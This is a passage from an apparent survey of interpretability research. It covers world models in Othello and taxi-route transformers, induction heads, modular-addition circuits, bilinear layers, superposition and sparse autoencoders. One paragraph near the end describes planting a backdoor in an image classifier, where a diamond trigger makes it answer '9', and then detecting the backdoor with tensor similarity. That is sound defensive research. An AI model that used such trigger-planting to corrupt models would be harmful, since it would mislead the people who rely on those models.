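Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that the board does not fully explain the network's predictions. From about the thirtieth move on, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board can be read. Perhaps a simpler shortcut is enough once most squares are full. Yet altering the network's internal board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with an average error of 0.11, so the network seems to use both the board and something else.

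None of this rules out the board being a real internal model, since researchers can still read it from the network and the network still uses it. But it does make the explanation longer. The game's rule for turning discs fits in a sentence and applies to every square, while the network uses many separate rules that a researcher can't work out just from knowing the game.

### Two routes to the same place

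Automata theory offers a test of transitions that requires no access to the activations. A deterministic finite automaton is a finite set of states with a rule that gives the next state for each permitted event. Board games fit this description, as do journeys through a city. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two states of the smallest automaton for a set of sequences differ exactly when some continuation is possible from one and not from the other. If q(s) is the state after history s, and L(s) the set of all continuations allowed after s, then

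$$q(s) = q(s') \iff L(s) = L(s')$$

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state, and different continuations after histories that lead to different states.

Checking only whether the next move is legal is a much weaker test. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one in seven does not track the board at all, but its moves are legal in more than 99 per cent of states. A column's height affects which moves are legal only once the column is full, so a test has to examine long continuations.

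The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way stretches of street. The researchers wrote each ride as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. One model learned from shortest paths, one from shortest paths with street lengths randomly changed to imitate traffic, and one from random walks. All three looked excellent by the older measures. For new pairs of places, 97 per cent of the shortest-path model's routes were the true shortest path.

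| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same state recognised | Different states told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The column on recognising the same state scores the model on whether it allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The last column gives the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the model also treats as distinguishing. A probe can find the taxi's location more than nine times in ten even in a model that nearly always makes different predictions for two routes to that location.

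When the researchers replaced one direction in ten with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability, the shortest-path model completed only 6 per cent of its journeys. The random-walk model still completed about half when they replaced three directions in four. But even a map reconstructed from that model's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors added at the rate the model made them, was much more accurate, so random errors alone do not explain the flaws in the model's map.

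The scores depend on a threshold. A language model gives every continuation some probability, so the researchers had to decide how probable a continuation must be to count as allowed (they chose 1 per cent per step). *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) is a later attempt to avoid a threshold by checking a model with adversarial sequences.

Vafa and colleagues also tested two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random games did well on both measures, but the one trained on championship games failed to treat most pairs of openings that lead to the same board as equivalent. A network can therefore approximate the correct transitions with a collection of local rules, provided its training data cover enough of the game.

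### Orbits without gravity

A network with a good model of its world should also learn new facts about that world quickly. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on this idea. The researchers train a network further on a small data set in which the answer depends only on the state of the world, look at its answers for other inputs, and repeat this with many such data sets. If the network relies on the state, it should usually give the same answer for two inputs with the same state and often give different answers for inputs with different states.

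Their main example recalls Kepler, who described the orbits of the planets, and Newton, who explained them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as lists of positions. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, which in Newton's theory is

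$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

with m₁ and m₂ for the two masses, r for the distance and G for a constant. For our own solar system they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces, and the remaining predictions were poor. In a larger experiment with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers. It found a different law for each of five samples, among them a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A comparison model that received the true state led the same program to Newton's law every time.

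The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the comparison model was given the masses and the network was not. A light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so acceleration is much easier to infer from positions than force is. But this does not explain why three of the five laws leave out distance altogether, although the network had access to it. Architecture may also matter. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier project that recovered Newton's law with a modified graph neural network, and *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) likewise links transformers' inductive biases, the kinds of solution they tend towards, to the world models they learn.

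The Othello results are harder to reconcile with the earlier ones. A transformer that had learned to predict moves scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. One that started the new tasks from random parameters scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not helped. Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason when they trained networks to output the board. The predicted boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The networks seemed to recover just enough of the board to determine the legal moves.

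I do not think this refutes the probing results. If a probe is right on 99.6 per cent of squares and its errors are independent, about a quarter of all 64-square boards will still contain a mistake. A probe also measures what a trained network represents, while the new test measures what further training builds on, so a network could represent the board and still fail the new test. But anyone who hopes an internal model will carry over to new tasks has to test for that directly.

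### A proof that capable agents must have a model

Experiments can only examine particular networks, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result. The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that do not change over time. The agent always sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. P is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer.

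The agent is a policy, a fixed rule that gives an action for every history and goal. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how it works, only that it is competent: for every goal with up to n subgoals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

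For a transition with probability 0.5, the error is at most about 0.07 when δ = 0.1 and n = 101. Reducing this limit tenfold requires goals about a hundred times as long. The agent may miss rare events altogether, because for a transition with probability 0.001, the same n and δ allow an error almost five times the probability itself.

The proof offers the agent a choice between two goals. It can try to take action a in state s on n occasions and arrive in s′ at most r times, or try to arrive there more than r times. A perfect agent chooses the likelier outcome, and its actions reveal the choice. As r increases from 0 to n, the agent switches from the second goal to the first near the median number of arrivals, which is about P(n + 1), where P is the probability that the action leads to s′. If n is 100 and the agent switches at about r = 30, an observer can infer that P is about 0.3. An imperfect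 agent switches less sharply, which adds to the error in the estimate.

Long goals are essential because, as the team shows in a second theorem, even an optimal policy may reveal nothing about the probabilities if the agent pursues only immediate results. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not by how much. Competence at every goal matters less in practice. In a simulation with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered probabilities still had a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

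The proof's main limitation for interpretability is that it relies only on the agent's actions. It applies equally to a transformer and to a lookup table with a row for every history and goal, and if the two act the same way, it yields the same probabilities for both. The parameters determine the policy, so they must contain this information in some form. But the procedure extracts it by querying the agent about many goals, not by applying a simple function to one layer's activations. The theorem therefore guarantees a model of the transitions but not a readable state, and Richens and colleagues say it does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

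The theorem also covers only fully observed environments, a restriction that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) sets out to remove. The theorem does not directly cover a network that only predicts the next token, because such a network is not guaranteed to reach goals.

### The dispute over language models

Nobody can write down the state of the world that produces ordinary text, so all three grades are harder to test in language models. *From Tokens to States* (2026) argues that these models do develop internal world models. Besides Othello-GPT, it cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found linear representations of places and dates in Llama-2. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg are more cautious about this finding because counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of such facts. The model may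 have copied that map from its data with little computation, in which case the state would be readable but perhaps not learned.

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) accepts that transformers can internalise such structure but describes them as often reactive rather than predictive, and as fragile when the structure of a problem changes. Some of the evidence for fragility dates from 2024, when Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on a measure of whether it accepted the same further statements after two equivalent sets of clues. That score is weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) still finds no consensus on how to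 test for a world model and notes that different tests lead to different conclusions.

Researchers have since found something close to the unused map in practice. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that define new meanings. Open-weight models encoded these meanings in their activations but had trouble using them, both to predict the next token and in a separate task. Even the best closed reasoning models tested could not use such new patterns reliably, but without access to their activations, researchers cannot tell whether these models failed to form the map or failed to use it. By September, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) had reported that a few worked examples in the prompt can help models use such representations. Whether a language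 model uses a map may therefore depend on the prompt as well as on the model's parameters.

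## Small transformers that can be taken apart exactly

Researchers guessed the labels "mine" and "yours" that made Othello-GPT's board easy to read, rather than deriving them. Small transformers without MLP layers require no such guess, because multiplying out the network's equations yields a complete list of its parts. Elhage and colleagues did this in 2021, and it is still the clearest case of researchers using mathematics to find where to start.

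### From layers to paths

Take a transformer with a single layer of attention heads, and leave out the rescaling steps and position information. Let tᵢ be the token at position i, written as a vector with a one in that token's place and zeros everywhere else. W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U the unembedding matrix. Each head h averages the vectors at positions j up to i with attention weights Aʰᵢⱼ, and multiplies the result by a value matrix and then an output matrix. These two matrices always act together, so one can write their product as a single matrix W_OV. The logits at position i are then

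$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

The first term is the direct path from the embedding to the output. It depends only on the current token, so it can only reflect which words tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other term is a path through one head. If a researcher records the attention weights on one run and holds them fixed on the next, the logits become a linear function of the tokens, and each path contributes to them separately.

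The attention weights come from the query and key matrices, which also act only as a product, W_QK:

$$A^h_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(t_i^{\top} W_E^{\top} W^h_{QK} W_E\, t_j\right)$$

The QK matrix determines a head's scores, which the softmax formula turns into attention weights, so it determines where the head attends. The OV matrix determines what the head copies from there to the output. Combining each matrix with the embedding and unembedding matrices produces a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so a researcher can look up the entries for actual words.

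The tables also explain mistakes. Suppose one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The QK table makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV table makes "keep" raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". But the OV table's effect doesn't depend on which word is attending, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the parameters of their one-layer models.

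The exact description is still long. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, far more than the head has parameters. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding the one-layer model to understanding a large database, because they know what every entry means but nobody can hold all the entries in mind. They tried to summarise the tables by their eigenvalues, which are mostly positive when tokens tend to raise their own probability. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model mainly copy, although the team doubted that this was the right way to define copying.

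### An induction head, step by step

With more layers, a path can pass through one head in each layer or skip the layer along the residual stream. A network with L layers of H heads therefore has

$$(1+H)^L$$

paths. Two layers of 12 heads give 13² = 169 of them: one direct path, 24 through a single head and 144 through two heads. A network with 96 layers of 96 heads, the size of GPT-3, has 97⁹⁶, or about 5 × 10¹⁹⁰. The expansion of its attention layers would still be exact, but no computer could list the terms.

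Elhage and colleagues could discard most of the paths in a two-layer model. They ran the model repeatedly with its attention patterns frozen, substituting stored head outputs to cut off the longer paths, and found that the 144 two-head paths together did little to improve its predictions. That left 25 paths, but this count takes the attention weights as fixed. The second layer's attention scores have their own expansion. The query and the key each read a residual stream with 13 contributions, which gives another 169 terms for each head. The induction head, the model's most interesting mechanism, depends on one of these terms.

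An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose the text is "cup red sky cup". The next word should be "red", because "red" followed "cup" last time. A head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies the token it finds there into the residual stream:

| Position | Token | Copied from the previous position | Matches "cup"? |
|---|---|---|---|
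| 1 | cup | nothing | no |
| 2 | red | cup | yes |
| 3 | sky | red | no |
| 4 | cup | sky | no |

The induction head is in the second layer. At position 4 it forms its query from the current token, "cup", but it forms its keys from the copied tokens in the third column. The only match is at position 2, so the head attends there. Its OV matrix then copies that position's own token, "red", to the output and raises the logit of "red". The score that makes this happen is

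$$\text{score}(4 \to 2) \approx t_{\text{cup}}^{\top} W_E^{\top}\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E\, t_{\text{cup}}$$

where "ind" marks the induction head and "prev" the head that copies from the previous position. A one-layer model can't do this, because its keys contain no information about neighbouring tokens.

Elhage and colleagues tested the account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are useless, and the heads still attended to the right places. The parameters also fit the account, because in every induction head the QK term favoured matching tokens and the OV table favoured copying. In 2023 Olah reported a software bug in the team's measurement of how strongly heads feed into each other. The corrected figures showed more interaction, including two induction heads that also rely on a head attending to the last several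 tokens. The correction did not change the basic mechanism, and the team found induction heads in much larger models too.

### Why MLP layers break the sum

A standard transformer has about two thirds of its parameters in MLP layers, where the path expansion fails. Suppose one path contributes +3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2. If the neuron replaces negative values with zero, it outputs 1 for the total. Applying the same rule to each path separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The neuron's output isn't the sum of what the paths would produce separately, and there is no unique way to divide it between them. Since many heads also exchange information with MLP layers, the expansion fully explains less than the remaining third of a real transformer.

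Researchers can also try to freeze the MLPs. According to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), the TensorLens method rewrites an entire transformer, MLPs included, as one linear operator that depends on the input. For a text of 1,024 tokens in GPT-2 Small, the operator would have about 600 billion entries. Each text requires its own operator, which describes that one run exactly, whereas the QK and OV tables hold for every text.

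### A network that adds on a circle

A full account of an MLP is still possible when the task has a known mathematical structure. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 4 heads and 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but learned to add the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed improvement is known as grokking.

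The team found that the trained network places the numbers on circles. For each of five frequencies k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), the embedding represents a number a by cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), where w_k = 2πk/113. The attention and MLP layers combine the two inputs according to school trigonometry:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\,\cos y - \sin x\,\sin y, \qquad x = w_k a,\quad y = w_k b$$

with a similar identity for the sine. The output matrices then give each candidate answer c approximately the logit

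$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

where α_k is the strength of each frequency. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency would barely separate it from the closest wrong answer, whose cosine is 0.998. With all five at equal strength, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one only about 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this in several ways. The map from neurons to logits is linear, and ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce it with an error below 0.55 per cent. Replacing the network's logits with the formula lowered the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula does the addition better than the network. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the logits greatly worsened performance, while deleting all the others improved it. When the team removed the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the loss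 rose to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing.

These tests are much stronger than most in the field, partly because the researchers could check every possible input. Their starting point came from the task, since numbers modulo 113 repeat every 113 steps and the standard tool for anything that repeats is the Fourier transform, which rewrites a function as a sum of waves. The team still had to notice the repetition in the activations, and reports that the analysis took a lot of manual work. Ordinary text has no known symmetry of this kind to start from.

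### Clocks and pizzas

Later in 2023, a small change to the network seemed to produce a different algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention weights were constant. They called the method that Nanda and colleagues had described the Clock, because it adds angles as a clock adds hours. The network with constant attention can't multiply its inputs in the attention layer. Instead, it averages the two points on the circle and works with the midpoint:

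$$\tfrac12(E_a + E_b) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint's direction gives the sum, and opposite directions give the same sum. Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza, because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc. The method can't distinguish between sums when the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. On a 12-hour dial, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles at once. It answered 32.8 per cent of problems correctly with only one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

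The Pizza method's predicted logits differ from the Clock method's by an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which makes the network less confident when a and b are far apart. For the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula 75 per cent.

This looked like a clear case of similar networks learning different algorithms for one task, until two papers disputed it in 2025. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all these networks follow one template, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each frequency in a network narrows the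 answer to a group of candidates, and several frequencies together identify one. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, which the team confirmed by training networks on many moduli.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues reanalysed the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. Before the nonlinearity, neurons in both networks compute roughly a wave in a plus a wave in b, and neurons that share a frequency trace out the Pizza's disc, even in the supposed Clock. Two dimensions explained over 99 per cent of these neurons' variation. The team concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

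This leaves most of the 2023 evidence intact. The newer work does not contradict Nanda and colleagues' finding that the neurons' outputs contain cos w(a + b) and that the network depends on it. The disagreement is mainly about where the multiplication happens. A nonlinearity can perform it, because squaring cos x + cos y, for instance, produces the term 2 cos x cos y. Whether the networks use "the same algorithm" also depends on how much detail the description includes. The networks share a template and a disc, but Zhong and colleagues measured different patterns in the networks' logits.

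Other variants use cruder waves. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that plain MLPs learn input weights close to square waves, which jump between two values. The researchers extracted the positions of these waves from networks trained on many wrong labels, which scored only 0.40 per cent. Idealised networks built from those positions scored 95.8 per cent, so the structure was already present in the networks that scored badly.

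Even for modular addition, researchers knew the right mathematics years before they could explain why training leads a network to use it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks through training to their final solution, which it describes as a majority vote among frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that the existing theory assumes Fourier waves matter, because it breaks the weights into waves from the start. It tries instead to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data.

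### Layers that multiply

Another response to the MLP problem is to change the network. A bilinear layer drops the nonlinear function σ and multiplies two linear maps of the input, number by number:

$$f(x) = D\big((Lx)\odot(Rx)\big), \qquad f_i(x) = \sum_{j,k}\Big(\sum_h D_{ih}L_{hj}R_{hk}\Big)x_j x_k$$

Here L, R and D are weight matrices and ⊙ is the number-by-number product. The bracket is a tensor, a table of numbers with three indices, and it describes the layer completely for every input. If the input is a sum u + v of two paths, the product splits exactly into four terms:

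$$Lu\odot Ru + Lu\odot Rv + Lv\odot Ru + Lv\odot Rv$$

The layer's output is therefore a sum over pairs of paths. Attention can take a similar form if the product of two linear attention patterns replaces softmax. Stacking such layers gives another polynomial, but its degree grows quickly. One of these attention layers has degree 5 and two stacked together have degree 25, so writing out every coefficient soon becomes impossible.

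Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, found a way to compare such networks without writing out the coefficients. Different parameters can define the same function: swapping L and R changes nothing, for example. Their measure, tensor similarity, removes these differences and then computes the cosine of the angle between two networks' tensors. For a single layer, it amounts to

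$$\mathrm{sim}(f,g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x)\cdot g(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)\rVert^2}}$$

averaged over random inputs x from a normal distribution. The researchers calculate this average exactly from the parameters, without running either network on any data. A score of 1 means that the two functions are identical up to a positive factor.

For deeper networks, the calculation proceeds layer by layer and removes only the symmetries within each layer. A network that squares two numbers and multiplies the squares computes the same function as one that multiplies the numbers and squares the product, but the two networks can score below 1. A score of 1 still proves that two deep networks compute the same function, but a lower score does not prove that they differ.

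One test involved a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer network to read house numbers, then trained it further with 10 per cent of the images carrying a small black diamond and the label "9". The network learned to answer "9" to 96 per cent of images with the diamond, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81 per cent. They compared copies of the network saved before and after this attack. Each score below is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them, so a higher score means a sharper contrast between the groups.

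| Comparison | Contrast |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on triggered images works best, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity works without that knowledge, although here the team had clean copies of the network to compare with. On modular addition, tensor similarity showed that the network was reorganising its frequencies long after it had reached perfect accuracy. It also distinguished stages in the training of a two-layer, attention-only language model with 2.9 million parameters, while the other measures mostly separated the earliest copies from the rest.

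This method provides part of the test of correctness that a framework needs, because it can check whether a proposed replacement computes the same function as the original. It does not find the replacement or explain it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments detect changes better than they trace them to particular components. They suggest comparing individual paths next, which would extend the expansion of Elhage and colleagues to networks with bilinear MLPs. The use of random inputs is another weakness, because two networks could agree on all real text and still differ on vectors that no text produces.

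The largest limitation is that the exact results hold only for networks built from multiplicative layers, which excludes most leading models. Performance may not be the main obstacle to wider use. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (2026), Logan Riggs trained language models with 500 million parameters and found that the multiplicative version needed about 4 per cent more data to reach the same loss. Allowing for flaws in the comparison, Riggs puts the true difference between 15 per cent worse and 10 per cent better. Even so, a company would have to train its model this way from the start, and a commenter on the post points out that the number of terms still grows exponentially when such a model is expanded term by term.

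*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) instead applies the algebra to ordinary language models, by training a separate multiplicative network to break up their activations into polynomials. Researchers can read the geometry of these polynomials from the network's weights. The language model itself remains as nonlinear as before, so they can analyze only the decomposition exactly. The method recovered a stable subspace of the activations, but the individual polynomials within it were not stable.

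## Which parts to describe: neurons, directions or learned features

Researchers cannot expand the MLP layers of an ordinary language model exactly, so they must first choose what to describe. They can study the network's own neurons, look for meaningful directions in the space of activations, or train a second network to propose features. The choice affects the length of the description. A list of GPT-2 Small's neurons ends at 36,864 entries, while a list of directions can grow whenever someone finds a new one.

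### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Neurons are an obvious place to begin because the architecture singles them out. The nonlinear function σ acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the axes of an MLP's hidden layer changes what the network computes, whereas the axes of the residual stream can be rotated without changing it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a set of axes like the hidden layer's a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a single neuron means, but it does not guarantee that the neuron has a clear meaning.

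Neurons in language models proved hard to interpret. Cammarata recalls a 2023 study at Anthropic in which a rater scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

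The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation, from superposition, which is one possible explanation of it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, "French" and "question", along the two diagonals between the neurons' axes. Both neurons then react to both features, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates the features completely. No rotation can do this under superposition, because the layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

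The idea that a rotation could separate features already assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that features correspond to directions and that a network represents several features at once by adding their vectors. If feature f has direction W_f and strength x_f, the activation vector is

$$a = \sum_f x_f\, W_f$$

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) quotes Olah's two-part version of the hypothesis. The first part is that features combine by addition, so the vector for informal feedback is the vector for feedback plus the vector for informal writing. The second is that a feature's intensity is the length of its vector, so an ambiguous reference to Monday produces a shorter "Monday" vector than a clear reference does. Well-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage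 and colleagues also give a reason to expect such representations: most of a network's arithmetic is linear, and a later layer can read a direction with one weighted sum. The features can still be highly nonlinear functions of the text.

### Five features in two dimensions

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but it has room for far more if they may overlap slightly. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which for d = 768 is 0.036, or two degrees away from a right angle. When k other features are active at full strength, their overlaps add noise of about

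$$\sqrt{k/d}$$

to the reading of any one feature. With 20 active features in 768 dimensions, the noise is about 0.16. A network can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, provided that only a few of them are active at a time.

Elhage and colleagues built a very small network in which this happens. It compresses n features into m numbers with a matrix W, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover them with the same matrix transposed:

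$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, b is a list of constants, and column W_i of the matrix is the direction for feature i. The features are artificial. Each one is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with a weight I_i for the importance of each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

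The team trained this network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and ignored the rest. When the features were rare, it kept all five. Their directions then point to the corners of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If every column has length one, the overlap between features i and j is

$$W_i \cdot W_j = \cos\big(72^\circ\,(i-j)\big)$$

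which comes to about 0.31 for neighbouring corners and −0.81 for corners further apart. From these overlaps one can work out what the network outputs for given inputs:

| Features present | Constant b | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 | −0.31 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
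| 1 and 3 | −0.31 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is present, ReLU removes the negative interference, and a small negative constant removes the rest. The constant also weakens the correct output, though longer columns can partly make up for this. The scheme fails when features 1 and 3 occur together, because their vectors largely cancel and the strongest output is for feature 2, which is absent.

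Whether such failures matter depends on how often features occur together. If the five features occur independently and each is present in half of all inputs, 81 per cent of inputs contain at least two. If each is present in 1 per cent of inputs, about one input in a thousand contains at least two, and the network gains more from storing three extra features than it loses when features occur together.

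Superposition requires the nonlinearity. Without ReLU, the network keeps only the m most important features, however rare they are. In experiments with 20 features in five dimensions, superposition began among the less important features, which at first formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues also found that small networks can compute the absolute values of features in superposition. They suggested that real networks might be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser networks, but said it was very unclear which findings carry over from small networks to real ones.

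Some of the toy model's behaviour also appears in real models. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT examined the output layers of open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, every token has a vector there, and the overlaps between vectors shrink in inverse proportion to the model's width. Some overlap is unavoidable in a model such as GPT-2 Small, which has 50,257 tokens but only 768 dimensions. The models could have neglected rare tokens, as the toy network neglects features that are usually present, but they do not.

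Evidence that networks also compute in superposition is weaker. In one toy model, 50 neurons appeared to compute 100 separate functions. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced this to an accidental mixing of the inputs in the training targets, and the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

### Features from a second network

If neurons are mixtures, researchers need a way to unmix them. Given an activation vector a, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) first computes a strength for each of its features and then adds up the corresponding directions:

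$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\, a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here W_e, b_e and b_d are learned parameters, and each direction d_i has length one. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features:

$$L = \lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, and the experimenter sets λ to decide how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. A popular variant has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest features. In early results, the median learned feature scored 12 on the scale where Anthropic's median neuron had scored 0.

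This loss does not depend on how the network uses its activations, so it can be lower for an SAE whose features the network does not use as units. Suppose a network represents "red" and "square" along perpendicular directions and adds them, each with strength 1, to represent a red square. If an SAE has one feature for each, its penalty on a red square is 2λ. Adding a "red square" feature along the diagonal lets it reconstruct the same vector with a single feature of strength √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. So if the SAE has room for another feature, training favours the combination, and the "red" feature then stops responding to red squares.

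Leask and colleagues showed in 2025 that features split as researchers enlarge the dictionary. Because experimenters choose the dictionary's size, they also partly choose the features. Even at a given dictionary size, Paulo and Belrose obtained different features when they trained SAEs on the same data from different random seeds.

Activations might, for example, be spread evenly around a circle, with an SAE using seven features to cover them. Seven evenly spaced directions give the same loss however the set is rotated, so the random seed determines which directions the SAE learns. Features that recur across many runs may still correspond to something in the network, but a single run doesn't show which ones recur. Barez and colleagues discuss splitting and instability across seeds as failure modes of SAEs, along with duplicate and "dead" features.

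The usual quality scores also do not identify the features a network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. Some copies had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a control, the researchers also replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so that no word had a consistent vector. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the stream has dimensions, about 262,000 for the largest model, and kept 32 of them active at a time.

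The researchers then sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it. The description's score measured how well a language model could use it to judge whether the marked words in other texts had activated the feature. In the larger models, descriptions of features from random transformers scored about as well as those from trained ones, while descriptions from the control scored near chance. The errors in reconstructing the activations were often similar too. In the smallest models, the trained transformers had an advantage.

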